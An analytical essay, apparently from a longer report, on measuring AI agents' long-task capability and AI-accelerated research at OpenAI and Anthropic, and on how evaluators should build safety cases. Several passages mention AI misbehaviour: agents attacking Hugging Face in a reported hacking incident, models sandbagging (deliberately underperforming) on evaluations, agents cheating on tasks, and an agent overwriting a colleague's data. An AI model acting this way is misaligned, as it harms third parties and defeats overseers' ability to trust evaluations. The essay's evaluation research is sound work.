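### Unrealistic tasks and unusual people

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity. He calls its tasks contrived and its sample of human testers small and biased.

METR largely concedes the first point. Its 2025 paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real work. One is that a program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended questions and judgement. The agent also doesn't have to deal with other agents, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. In a real laboratory, an agent might waste a week of scarce computing time on a badly designed experiment.

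In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. On this evidence, a 12-hour horizon in software can't be applied to another occupation, or even to all the work of an AI researcher.

Critics can now also cite evidence from real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do inside AI companies. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed only 46% of its own two- to four-hour research tasks.

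But artificial tasks can also make agents look worse than they are. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had converted a giant game to run on another system. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts such projects at weeks or months of human work. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested. All three projects had unusually precise specifications, so an agent could keep testing its work against a known goal. An agent's success may depend as much on how well a task is specified as on how long the task takes.

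Witkin's complaint about the human testers affects the horizons differently from their growth. METR reports that most of its testers attended leading universities, so they are far from typical. Very able testers would finish faster than ordinary professionals and make the horizons look too short. Their unfamiliarity with the tasks has the opposite effect, and METR thinks its human times are probably too long for an expert with the usual background knowledge.

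Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out, so claims such as "this model can do 12 hours of human work" deserve little confidence. The claim that horizons double every few months is much safer, because ErnestScribbler's checks hardly changed it. A biased sample could overturn it only if the bias differed between short and long tasks. METR could test for that by giving the same group of people tasks of every length and publishing their failures along with their completion times.

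## Laboratory records, incidents and staff surveys

METR chooses tasks that a newcomer can attempt and a grader can score. Inside an AI company, researchers give agents whatever work they need done, including badly described jobs in code that nobody outside the company has seen. A record of how those jobs turn out is a useful check on the benchmarks. OpenAI published such a record in September 2026 and extended it in November.

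### How OpenAI judged its agents

OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether the jobs had succeeded. The company grouped the jobs by how long a person would probably have taken and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. It left out any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users.

The human times are estimates, and leaving out uncertain outcomes could shift the success rates in either direction. If agents clearly succeed at 40 jobs out of 100, clearly fail at 40, and the other 20 outcomes are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

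Some of OpenAI's other evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. One team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Agents now seem to provide much of this help.

The record covers only jobs that staff gave to agents. In the hacking incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which is evidence of sustained, coordinated activity that no such score measures. OpenAI paused some of its training as a result, and METR's *Featured Research* lists an investigation of how the agents reasoned and collaborated.

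### Results by length and kind of work

On jobs that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On four- to eight-hour jobs, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also broke the results down by kind of work, and the Russian technology site ixbt.com gives two more rates in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

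| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference software, which runs finished models | 25% |

Rates are also uneven across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August to October rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

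Monitoring a run means reading a long stream of measurements, so the 79% figure is mildly encouraging about work with long inputs. But the person who assigns the monitoring can usually describe the problems to look for, whereas someone who builds a test environment has to decide what is worth testing.

The November rates count only unaided successes. In the September record, people stepped in at least once during over half of the successful four- to eight-hour jobs. Some may have reminded the agent of an earlier result, which would suggest weak long-context reasoning. Others may have told it which experiment was worth running, which would suggest poor judgement. Readers can't tell from the number of interventions which was more common.

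### Which jobs staff hand over

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring jobs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference software jobs, where agents succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the jobs, the overall success rate is 36%. If it grows to half, the rate rises to 52%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of job.

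Between January and August, agents produced notably more text for monitoring runs and giving technical help, which they do well, and this may have raised their overall success rate. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level jobs, which would lower the rate and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could remove both effects by giving each new model the same set of old jobs.

High-level planning still accounts for a tiny share of the agents' output. That share is a poor measure of influence, because a decision to drop a research direction may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines. OpenAI says separately that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

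### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

Google DeepMind published a similar chart, though for a single period, when it announced its new frontier model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Using both companies' data, Naam calculates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents reach 80% success only on very short jobs, about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google.

Benchmarks suggest far longer horizons. When METR hasn't measured a model, forecasters can estimate its horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five points on the index. Naam puts the resulting estimates at 33 times OpenAI's figure (about nine hours) and 41 times Google's (about six hours).

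Naam raised the success rates behind his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers and for failures in the agents' tools. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the difference between 16 and nine minutes doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better.

How each source defines an hour's work matters more. METR's testers are new to each task, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert who knows its code, a 16-minute job there could take up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. With a tenfold difference, the gaps would shrink from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would close gaps of that size in six or seven months.

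Naam accepts that experts are faster, but points out that his gaps are much larger than tenfold, so a tenfold correction for expert speed doesn't remove them. The remaining gaps are still small enough for errors in the benchmark estimate to matter, since a ten-point error on the index would change the estimated horizon fourfold. The correction also may not apply in full, because OpenAI describes its times only as what a human would need.

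### The 80% horizon and the 50% horizon

Naam also argues that progress on real work is slow. By his calculation, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* forecast would predict. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If agents have odds of success $o_1$ on jobs of length $t$ and $o_2$ on jobs twice as long, METR's curve gives

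$$\beta = \log_2\frac{o_1}{o_2}, \qquad h = t\,o_1^{1/\beta},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness, as before. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of OpenAI's two groups, the curve gives these horizons:

| | Steepness | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.00 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

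The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam found, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. Agents' success rate on four- to eight-hour jobs nearly tripled, yet judging by the 80% figures alone, they would seem to have almost stopped improving at real research.

These horizons are rough because two success rates determine the whole curve, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than any job in either group. The changing mix of jobs also affects the estimates. The October estimate is close to Naam's 16 minutes, but the match may be partly luck because only his figure was adjusted.

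A mixture of easy and hard jobs would produce the flatter October curve, as in the invented example in the theory section. OpenAI's breakdown shows such a mixture, with success rates from 25% to 79%. We can therefore infer little about any one kind of work from an 80% horizon for all of it together. A researcher could reasonably leave an agent to watch a training run for hours but check every change it makes to the inference software.

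Agents with short horizons can also be very useful to companies. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Argon agents are helping Google translate large programs into another programming language, including projects of more than 800,000 lines. A job that size has to consist of many smaller pieces, each of which people or tests can check before the next one depends on it.

Naam's evidence is strong evidence against using a benchmark horizon to decide how long to leave an agent unsupervised. It is much weaker evidence that AI is having little effect on the pace of research, because that effect depends on what people and agents achieve together.

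### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of research directly. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their conclusions on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 staff, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the report at length.

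The main public result uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is close to the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Overall, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models raise this result, so an outsider who tracked only released models would have seen a smaller acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says three of these newer models finished training between July and October.

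METR estimated that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. By that estimate, if the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7. METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people rather than through agents doing research alone, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

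Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its broad conclusions. Readers can see only a trend on an index that Anthropic maintains, along with METR's word that the redacted evidence supports its interpretation. METR says this requires more trust in its judgement than is ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

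Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is somewhat persuasive for a company worried about a race, but it would justify hiding the best evidence of any acceleration, whatever its cause. Showing the unredacted evidence to a second outside reviewer would be a reasonable compromise.

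### Spending, catching up or AI

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation, which Naam summarises: faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much of the gain came from AI. A company that hires more researchers, buys more data and runs more experiments would expect to progress faster even if its staff had no AI help.

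METR's report addresses only part of this. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a laboratory also spends money on staff, data, smaller experiments and the agents themselves. Spending on agents makes the two explanations hard to separate. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. If economists count such computing as spending on inputs, they may attribute to spending the same gain that METR attributes to AI.

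McCandlish was replying to METR, not the economists, but his statement is relevant to the question. He wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and that "it's hard to say exactly how much", which is more cautious than METR's 80%. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

Part of the acceleration could also be Anthropic catching up. Todd noted earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic had lagged on the Epoch index and might just have caught up. If the leading models across the industry gain 14 points a year, a company that goes from gaining 10 to gaining 19 has sped up 1.9 times, but is only about 1.4 times as fast as the industry. METR lists an unusually slow start as a reason its figure might be too high. Another reason is that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check.

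Todd also suggested an unusually large training run as an explanation, since Claude Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this explanation for the whole year.

Results from OpenAI make the catching-up explanation more plausible. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for the industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two versions use different benchmarks, and OpenAI says its models score higher on the internal version, so this small difference may not be real. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, yet its index shows nothing like a doubling. AI help may have offset research getting harder, in which case progress would have slowed without it.

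AI assistance probably caused a substantial part of Anthropic's acceleration, since METR saw the internal evidence and Anthropic's own researcher broadly agreed. The public evidence is too limited to support a figure as definite as 80%.

### Faster research with agents that often fail

An agent can save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a job takes a researcher $T$ hours. The researcher hands it to an agent, spends $c$ hours explaining it and checking the result, and does the job personally if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the average time is

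$$c + (1-p)\,T.$$

Suppose a job takes a researcher three hours alone, the agent succeeds at OpenAI's 46% rate, and explaining the job and checking the result takes 15 minutes. With the agent, the researcher then spends an average of about 1.9 hours per job. This is 1.6 times as fast as working alone, even though the agent fails at most of the jobs.

The gain depends on how quickly the researcher can recognise a failure. Delegation stops saving time when $c$ exceeds $pT$, which in this example is just under an hour and 25 minutes. According to TechRadar's account of OpenAI's update, agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. A mistake that escapes the check does even more damage and could ruin a two-week investigation, as the crashed run in the arithmetic example nearly did.

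By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their busiest times. The researcher still directs the project as a whole, so the agents can speed it up even if they could not manage it alone.

METR had raised this possibility before its investigation. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. The later findings at Anthropic strengthen that criticism. An agent's failure to work reliably on its own is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory's progress won't speed up.

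### What staff surveys can show

Staff know things that no benchmark measures, such as which results mattered and how often they had to redo an agent's work. But to estimate AI's effect on their speed, they have to imagine doing the same work without it, which people do poorly. METR (2026) reports that people in an early 2025 trial overestimated the time AI saved them on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. For example, someone who felt that AI had cut the time by 20% might actually have taken 20% longer.

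Anthropic began to rely on such judgements once its models had mastered most of its automated tests of research ability. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the deciding evidence was a survey. The model would stay below the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't replace a junior researcher and most estimated that it made them less than three times as productive.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this rule could easily clear a dangerous model. He argued that if a quarter of the staff thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could, yet the model would pass. He wanted Anthropic to lower the bar, publish the exact questions and make sure respondents had used the model for more than a week or two. He agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but based this on other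 evidence, including METR's time horizons.

Heavy users reported a median speed-up of about twofold and a mean above threefold, so a few people must have reported very large gains. A rule based on the majority leaves out these reports. Those people may have exaggerated, or they may have been the first to learn how to use the model well.

METR found similar faults in the survey behind the risk report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Staff might all answer no to a coarse question, such as whether a model could replace a junior researcher, even if the model already does half of a junior researcher's work.

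### Twelve times as productive?

In October 2026, Anthropic employees answered informal Slack polls about how much more productive the company's latest internal model made them. The Indian Express reported an average of around 12 times, about double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae described 12 times as the upper end. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

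A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a 1.9-fold gain for the company. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when researchers write code faster. If the pace of progress rose with the fourth root of staff productivity, a twelvefold gain would make progress $12^{1/4}$, or about 1.9, times as fast. But the exponent was chosen to make the figures agree, so the match isn't evidence that the polls are accurate.

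People may also be honestly reporting how much faster the agent did a task, rather than how much time it saved them. Suppose an agent takes an hour to build charts that would have taken a researcher 12 hours by hand. The researcher reports a twelvefold gain, but would never have made the charts without the agent. The time saved is real only if the charts were worth 12 hours of the researcher's work.

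Counting what people produce avoids the problem of memory but brings other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the average researcher's output under any of several standard economic models. One simple model shows why the answer is well below eight. Let research output be

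$$Y = C^{a}\,W^{1-a},$$

where $C$ is code, $W$ is all other work and $a$ is the importance of code. With $a = \frac{1}{3}$, eight times as much code doubles the output. But if agents write twice as many lines for the same purpose, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises only 1.6 times. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

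Controlled trials can instead underestimate how much AI helps. In a later trial, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR's estimate of its effect is likely too low. The most enthusiastic users may also have stayed out of the trial. As people come to rely on agents, it gets harder to recruit a comparison group willing to work without them.

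Forecasters who distrusted self-reports also made mistakes. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Staff estimates are probably too high, but that doesn't justify assuming the true effect is close to zero.

### What researchers would give up, and who had the ideas

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive ($10/6$). That is far below 12, and it would be lower still if a team could lose its least productive members first. The answers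 are hypothetical because nobody had to give anything up.

In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The question closely resembles OpenAI's definition of "High" capability in self-improvement. The result is fairly strong evidence that researchers find the model at least as useful as such an engineer. It doesn't show that the model could do the engineer's job, since researchers may prefer an agent because it answers immediately, works all night and can run in many copies.

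OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

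These accounts are some of the little evidence available about judgement in real research, and they suggest that agents are beginning to contribute to it. They also come from the people most likely to remember their own part. OpenAI presumably has the conversations in which the ideas developed, and reviewers could read them to see who suggested what. One pre-training researcher still claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

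## How evaluators should interpret the results

The best models can now find almost any passage in a million tokens, yet OpenAI's agents, working alone, still fail at more than half of their research jobs that take two hours or longer. The implications of these results for a capability threshold depend on whether the evaluator is trying to show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, because a test suited to one aim is often poorly suited to the other.

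### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

The numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The test is a set of long tasks that need both long-context reasoning and in-context adaptation. Of the models that have crossed the threshold, 95% would pass. So would 60% of those that haven't, because a model can have both abilities and still lack the judgement that research requires. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability to

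$$\frac{0.10\times 0.95}{0.10\times 0.95+0.90\times 0.60}\approx 15\%,$$

and a failure lowers it to

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.05}{0.10\times 0.05+0.90\times 0.40}\approx 1.4\%.$$

A pass barely changes the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model is over the threshold, but a failure cuts it to about a seventh. A failure lowers the estimate this much only because models over the threshold almost never fail. If a poor harness makes 30% of them fail, the estimate after a failure is 7.7%, not far below the starting estimate.

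| Invented case | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation | 10% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Weak elicitation | 10% | 11% | 7.7% |
| Good elicitation | 50% | 61% | 11% |
| Weak elicitation | 50% | 54% | 43% |
| Much harder test | 10% | 82% | 6.3% |

The test in the last row might be an original research project that experts have to accept. Of the models over the threshold, 40% pass, compared with only 1% of the others. Passing is therefore strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing is only weak evidence that it is safe, because most dangerous models would fail too. Evaluators need a hard test like this one to identify dangerous models and an easier one to rule out danger.

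The starting probability matters just as much. A laboratory that expects to reach its threshold soon can't reasonably start from 10%. If it starts from 50%, a failure under weak elicitation should lower its estimate only slightly.

Doctors can measure how often a test misses a disease by trying it on patients known to have it. Evaluators have no set of models known to have crossed the threshold, so they can't measure the 95% in the example and have to argue for it instead.

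Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that anyone can make that argument. They write that a success proves a model can do at least that much, but a failure is not strong evidence that it can't. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could retry.

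A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts during use, so in-context adaptation is a reason to distrust low scores on other tests. It is also an ability worth measuring separately.

Their conclusion is sound for a model that fails narrowly, but it seems too strong for one that fails by a wide margin. A better harness would not turn GPT-2, a model from 2019, into an automated researcher. A central question for anyone using a failed test as evidence of safety is how wide the margin has to be.

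### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates four kinds of argument with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). Low scores on dangerous-capability tests support an inability argument, which holds that the system couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions.

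Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, write out such an argument for cyberattacks. They state the assumptions behind its steps and list "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. A similar argument about AI research might look like this:

| Claim | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't double the pace of AI research | Only agents working alone could do that | People and agents double the pace together |
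| Working alone requires both abilities | No substitute is good enough | Careful notes and extensive search make up for a weak model |
| A model with both abilities would pass the test | The tasks resemble real projects | The test bans tools that a laboratory would use |
| The model fails the test | Evaluators saw its best performance | A better harness or more tokens would have produced a pass |
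| It will still fail after release | Later improvements will be small | Someone builds a much better harness |

The first assumption looks doubtful, given METR's evidence that AI has sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. A developer would need a separate argument about assistance, which a test of unaided agents can't supply.

Adequate elicitation is hard to define, but in 2024 METR proposed treating it as adequate if another team could not quickly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test. It also recommended a token budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour a task would need. If a developer must be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold but the confidence interval includes the threshold, METR said evaluators should repeat all the tasks until the interval excludes it, with a correction for stopping early. Otherwise, the developer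 should treat the model as above the threshold. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours would not have shown that it was below a hypothetical 40-hour threshold, because the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Clymer and colleagues recommend going beyond prompts and harnesses by training the model on human demonstrations of the test tasks. If the model still fails, the evidence that it can't do the tasks is much stronger. This is practical for tasks that take a few minutes. For a two-week research project, demonstrations are expensive, and each shows only one way of doing the work, so a model that would have succeeded in another way could still fail.

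Training also helps against sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the hidden ability, which prompting didn't do reliably. Training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters little to an evaluator who wants to rule out a danger, because they need the model's highest score, whatever the reason for the earlier low one.

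The result may not carry over to long tasks. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that a model taking many steps soon reaches situations unlike those in its training examples, and that a capable model might notice the difference and underperform there. It was an open question whether advanced models could do this.

The last claim in the table needs a margin for later improvements. To take invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks a horizon of 160 hours would be dangerous and its model reaches 20 hours. The margin is eightfold, or three doublings. If a better harness doubles the horizon, two doublings remain, and at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, new models would use those up in about seven months. An inability argument that covers a whole series of models therefore needs an expiry date.

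The margin also has to be wider if the developer publishes the model's weights. A developer that keeps them secure can watch for better harnesses and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities will become harder to make as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on these arguments, and later ones on arguments that a system won't use its dangerous abilities to cause harm. For automated research, this would mean showing that monitoring and limits on computing power keep the agents' work under control.

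### How much reliability a use requires

OpenAI's agents complete about 35% of four- to eight-hour jobs without help. Whether that is high or low depends on what happens to the failures. If an agent makes five independent attempts at one job and a perfect checker picks out any success, the chance of getting a correct result is

$$1-0.65^5\approx 88\%.$$

If a project consists of five jobs in a row, each of which needs a correct result from the one before, and nobody checks the work, the chance of completing it is

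$$0.35^5\approx 0.5\%.$$

Real attempts at the same problem aren't independent, however. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on 500 real software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on average, almost the same rate as in the example. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, well short of the 88% expected if attempts were independent, and 15.5% in all five, far more than the expected 0.5%. As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, success depended heavily on the problem. But the agent would still solve five different randomly chosen problems in a row only about 0.5% of the time, because solving one doesn't make the next one easier.

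Perfect checkers are also rare. In the next table, the agent makes up to five independent attempts and stops at the first result the checker accepts. The checker accepts every correct result and some share of the wrong ones.

| Wrong results the checker accepts | Ends with a correct result | Ends with a wrong result | Ends with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| One in ten | 79% | 15% | 7% |
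| Half | 52% | 48% | Under 1% |
| All | 35% | 65% | 0% |

Work on faster training code is close to the top row. A program can time each version and test whether the trained model is still as good, so a laboratory can benefit from an agent that usually fails. Checking also helps with long projects. If the laboratory can check each of the five jobs perfectly and allow five attempts at each, the chance of completing the project rises from 0.5% to about 54%.

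Deciding which of two research directions to pursue is closer to the bottom rows. It may take months to learn whether the choice was right, and a reviewer who could reliably pick the better proposal would need the agent less. A checker that tested only the engineering would probably have accepted the two research results that the papers' original authors rejected. Extra attempts add little on tasks like this, and the agent has to be right much more often on its own.

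Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Scoring six out of ten when someone else scores four doesn't make a person 50% better at mathematics. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent may matter, while for scientific breakthroughs any success rate above zero could be transformative. When a long-context score doubles, evaluators should therefore ask which uses have become possible, because the doubling itself has no fixed meaning.

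*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends stricter reliability requirements for agents that work with less supervision. They write that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. This is good advice for a company deciding whether to trust an agent, but it could mislead an evaluator looking for danger. A laboratory racing to improve its models, or a criminal with time to retry, may find a 35% success rate good enough.

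### What to report

A single percentage can't serve all these purposes. Reports on long-context reasoning and in-context adaptation would be far more useful with the following results.

| Result | What it helps readers to judge |
|---|---|
| Success for each combination of task length and input length | Whether the agent struggles with long work or with long text |
| Horizons at 50%, 80% and, if the data allow, higher rates | Which uses the agent is dependable enough for |
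| Average success, at least one success in $k$ runs, and success in all $k$ | Whether retrying would help |
| Success at several token budgets | Whether the agent was still improving when it reached the limit |
| The harness, including its memory, tools and handling of context | How much of the score belongs to the model |
| Scores before and after practice | Whether the agent learned or simply started out better |
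| How often people stepped in, and how serious the failures were | How much supervision the agent needs |

Evaluators need the combinations in the first row because long tasks usually come with long histories. If an agent fails at eight-hour tasks with 500,000 tokens of history, evaluators should also try eight-hour tasks with short histories and short tasks with long ones.

Repeated runs matter more than many evaluators assume. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup. Setting the model's temperature to zero should in theory remove the randomness, but it didn't. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

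The number of runs needed to detect a real difference follows from a standard formula. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points and the true difference between two agents is $\delta$ points, each agent needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With the median variation in the study, 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes nine runs and a one-point difference takes 36. Few evaluators could afford 36 runs of tasks that last for days, so small differences on such tasks deserve little attention.

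Running the same tasks more times doesn't show whether the result would hold on other tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that the reliability of a ranking of agents is about 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks come from nine. Money is probably better spent on varied tasks than on a larger set of similar ones.

The study by Bjarnason and colleagues also shows why a score means little unless the reader knows which harness was used. With a minimal harness, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems, twice as many as DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4%. With the harness on which DeepSWE-preview had trained, the two were almost level, at 34.9% and 34.4%. An evaluator who saw only the second comparison would have missed the large difference in the first.

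*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for reporting on agents. Evaluators would report the model, harness, costs and repeated trials, describe the test environment, and keep records of what the agent did. They would also give separate counts of the tasks that the agent attempted, completed technically, completed within the rules, and completed in a way that passed an outside check. The last two distinctions would be especially useful for research agents. If an agent cheated, the run could count as technically complete but outside the rules, and readers could see how much the score depended on such runs.

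*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) divides all the tokens an agent used, including those in failed attempts, by the number of tasks it solved. If ten attempts use a million tokens each and two succeed, the result is five million tokens per solved task. A laboratory needs this figure to decide whether retrying is worthwhile.

Rabanser and colleagues propose a fuller profile of reliability, with 12 measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Reliability improved much less than accuracy. The models performed well when tools broke but often did worse when the researchers just reworded the instructions.

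One of their measures needs careful reading. If an agent's success rate on task $t$ is $p_t$, its consistency is the average over all tasks of

$$(2p_t-1)^2.$$

On this measure of consistency, an agent scores 1 if it always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, and 0 if it has an even chance of solving each task. An agent that fails every time also scores 1. If an agent goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its consistency score falls even though it has improved. This may partly explain why consistency has lagged behind accuracy.

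The results on predictability matter more for long research projects. Newer models are better calibrated, so when they say they are 70% confident, they succeed closer to 70% of the time. But on one of the two benchmarks, they are no better than older models at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help a researcher decide which results to check.

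The researchers keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. For agents with memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the list, and recommends measuring the whole course of a task as well as its result. A research agent that reaches the right answer after overwriting a colleague's data would look perfect if evaluators checked only the answer.

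### Testing a system as it changes

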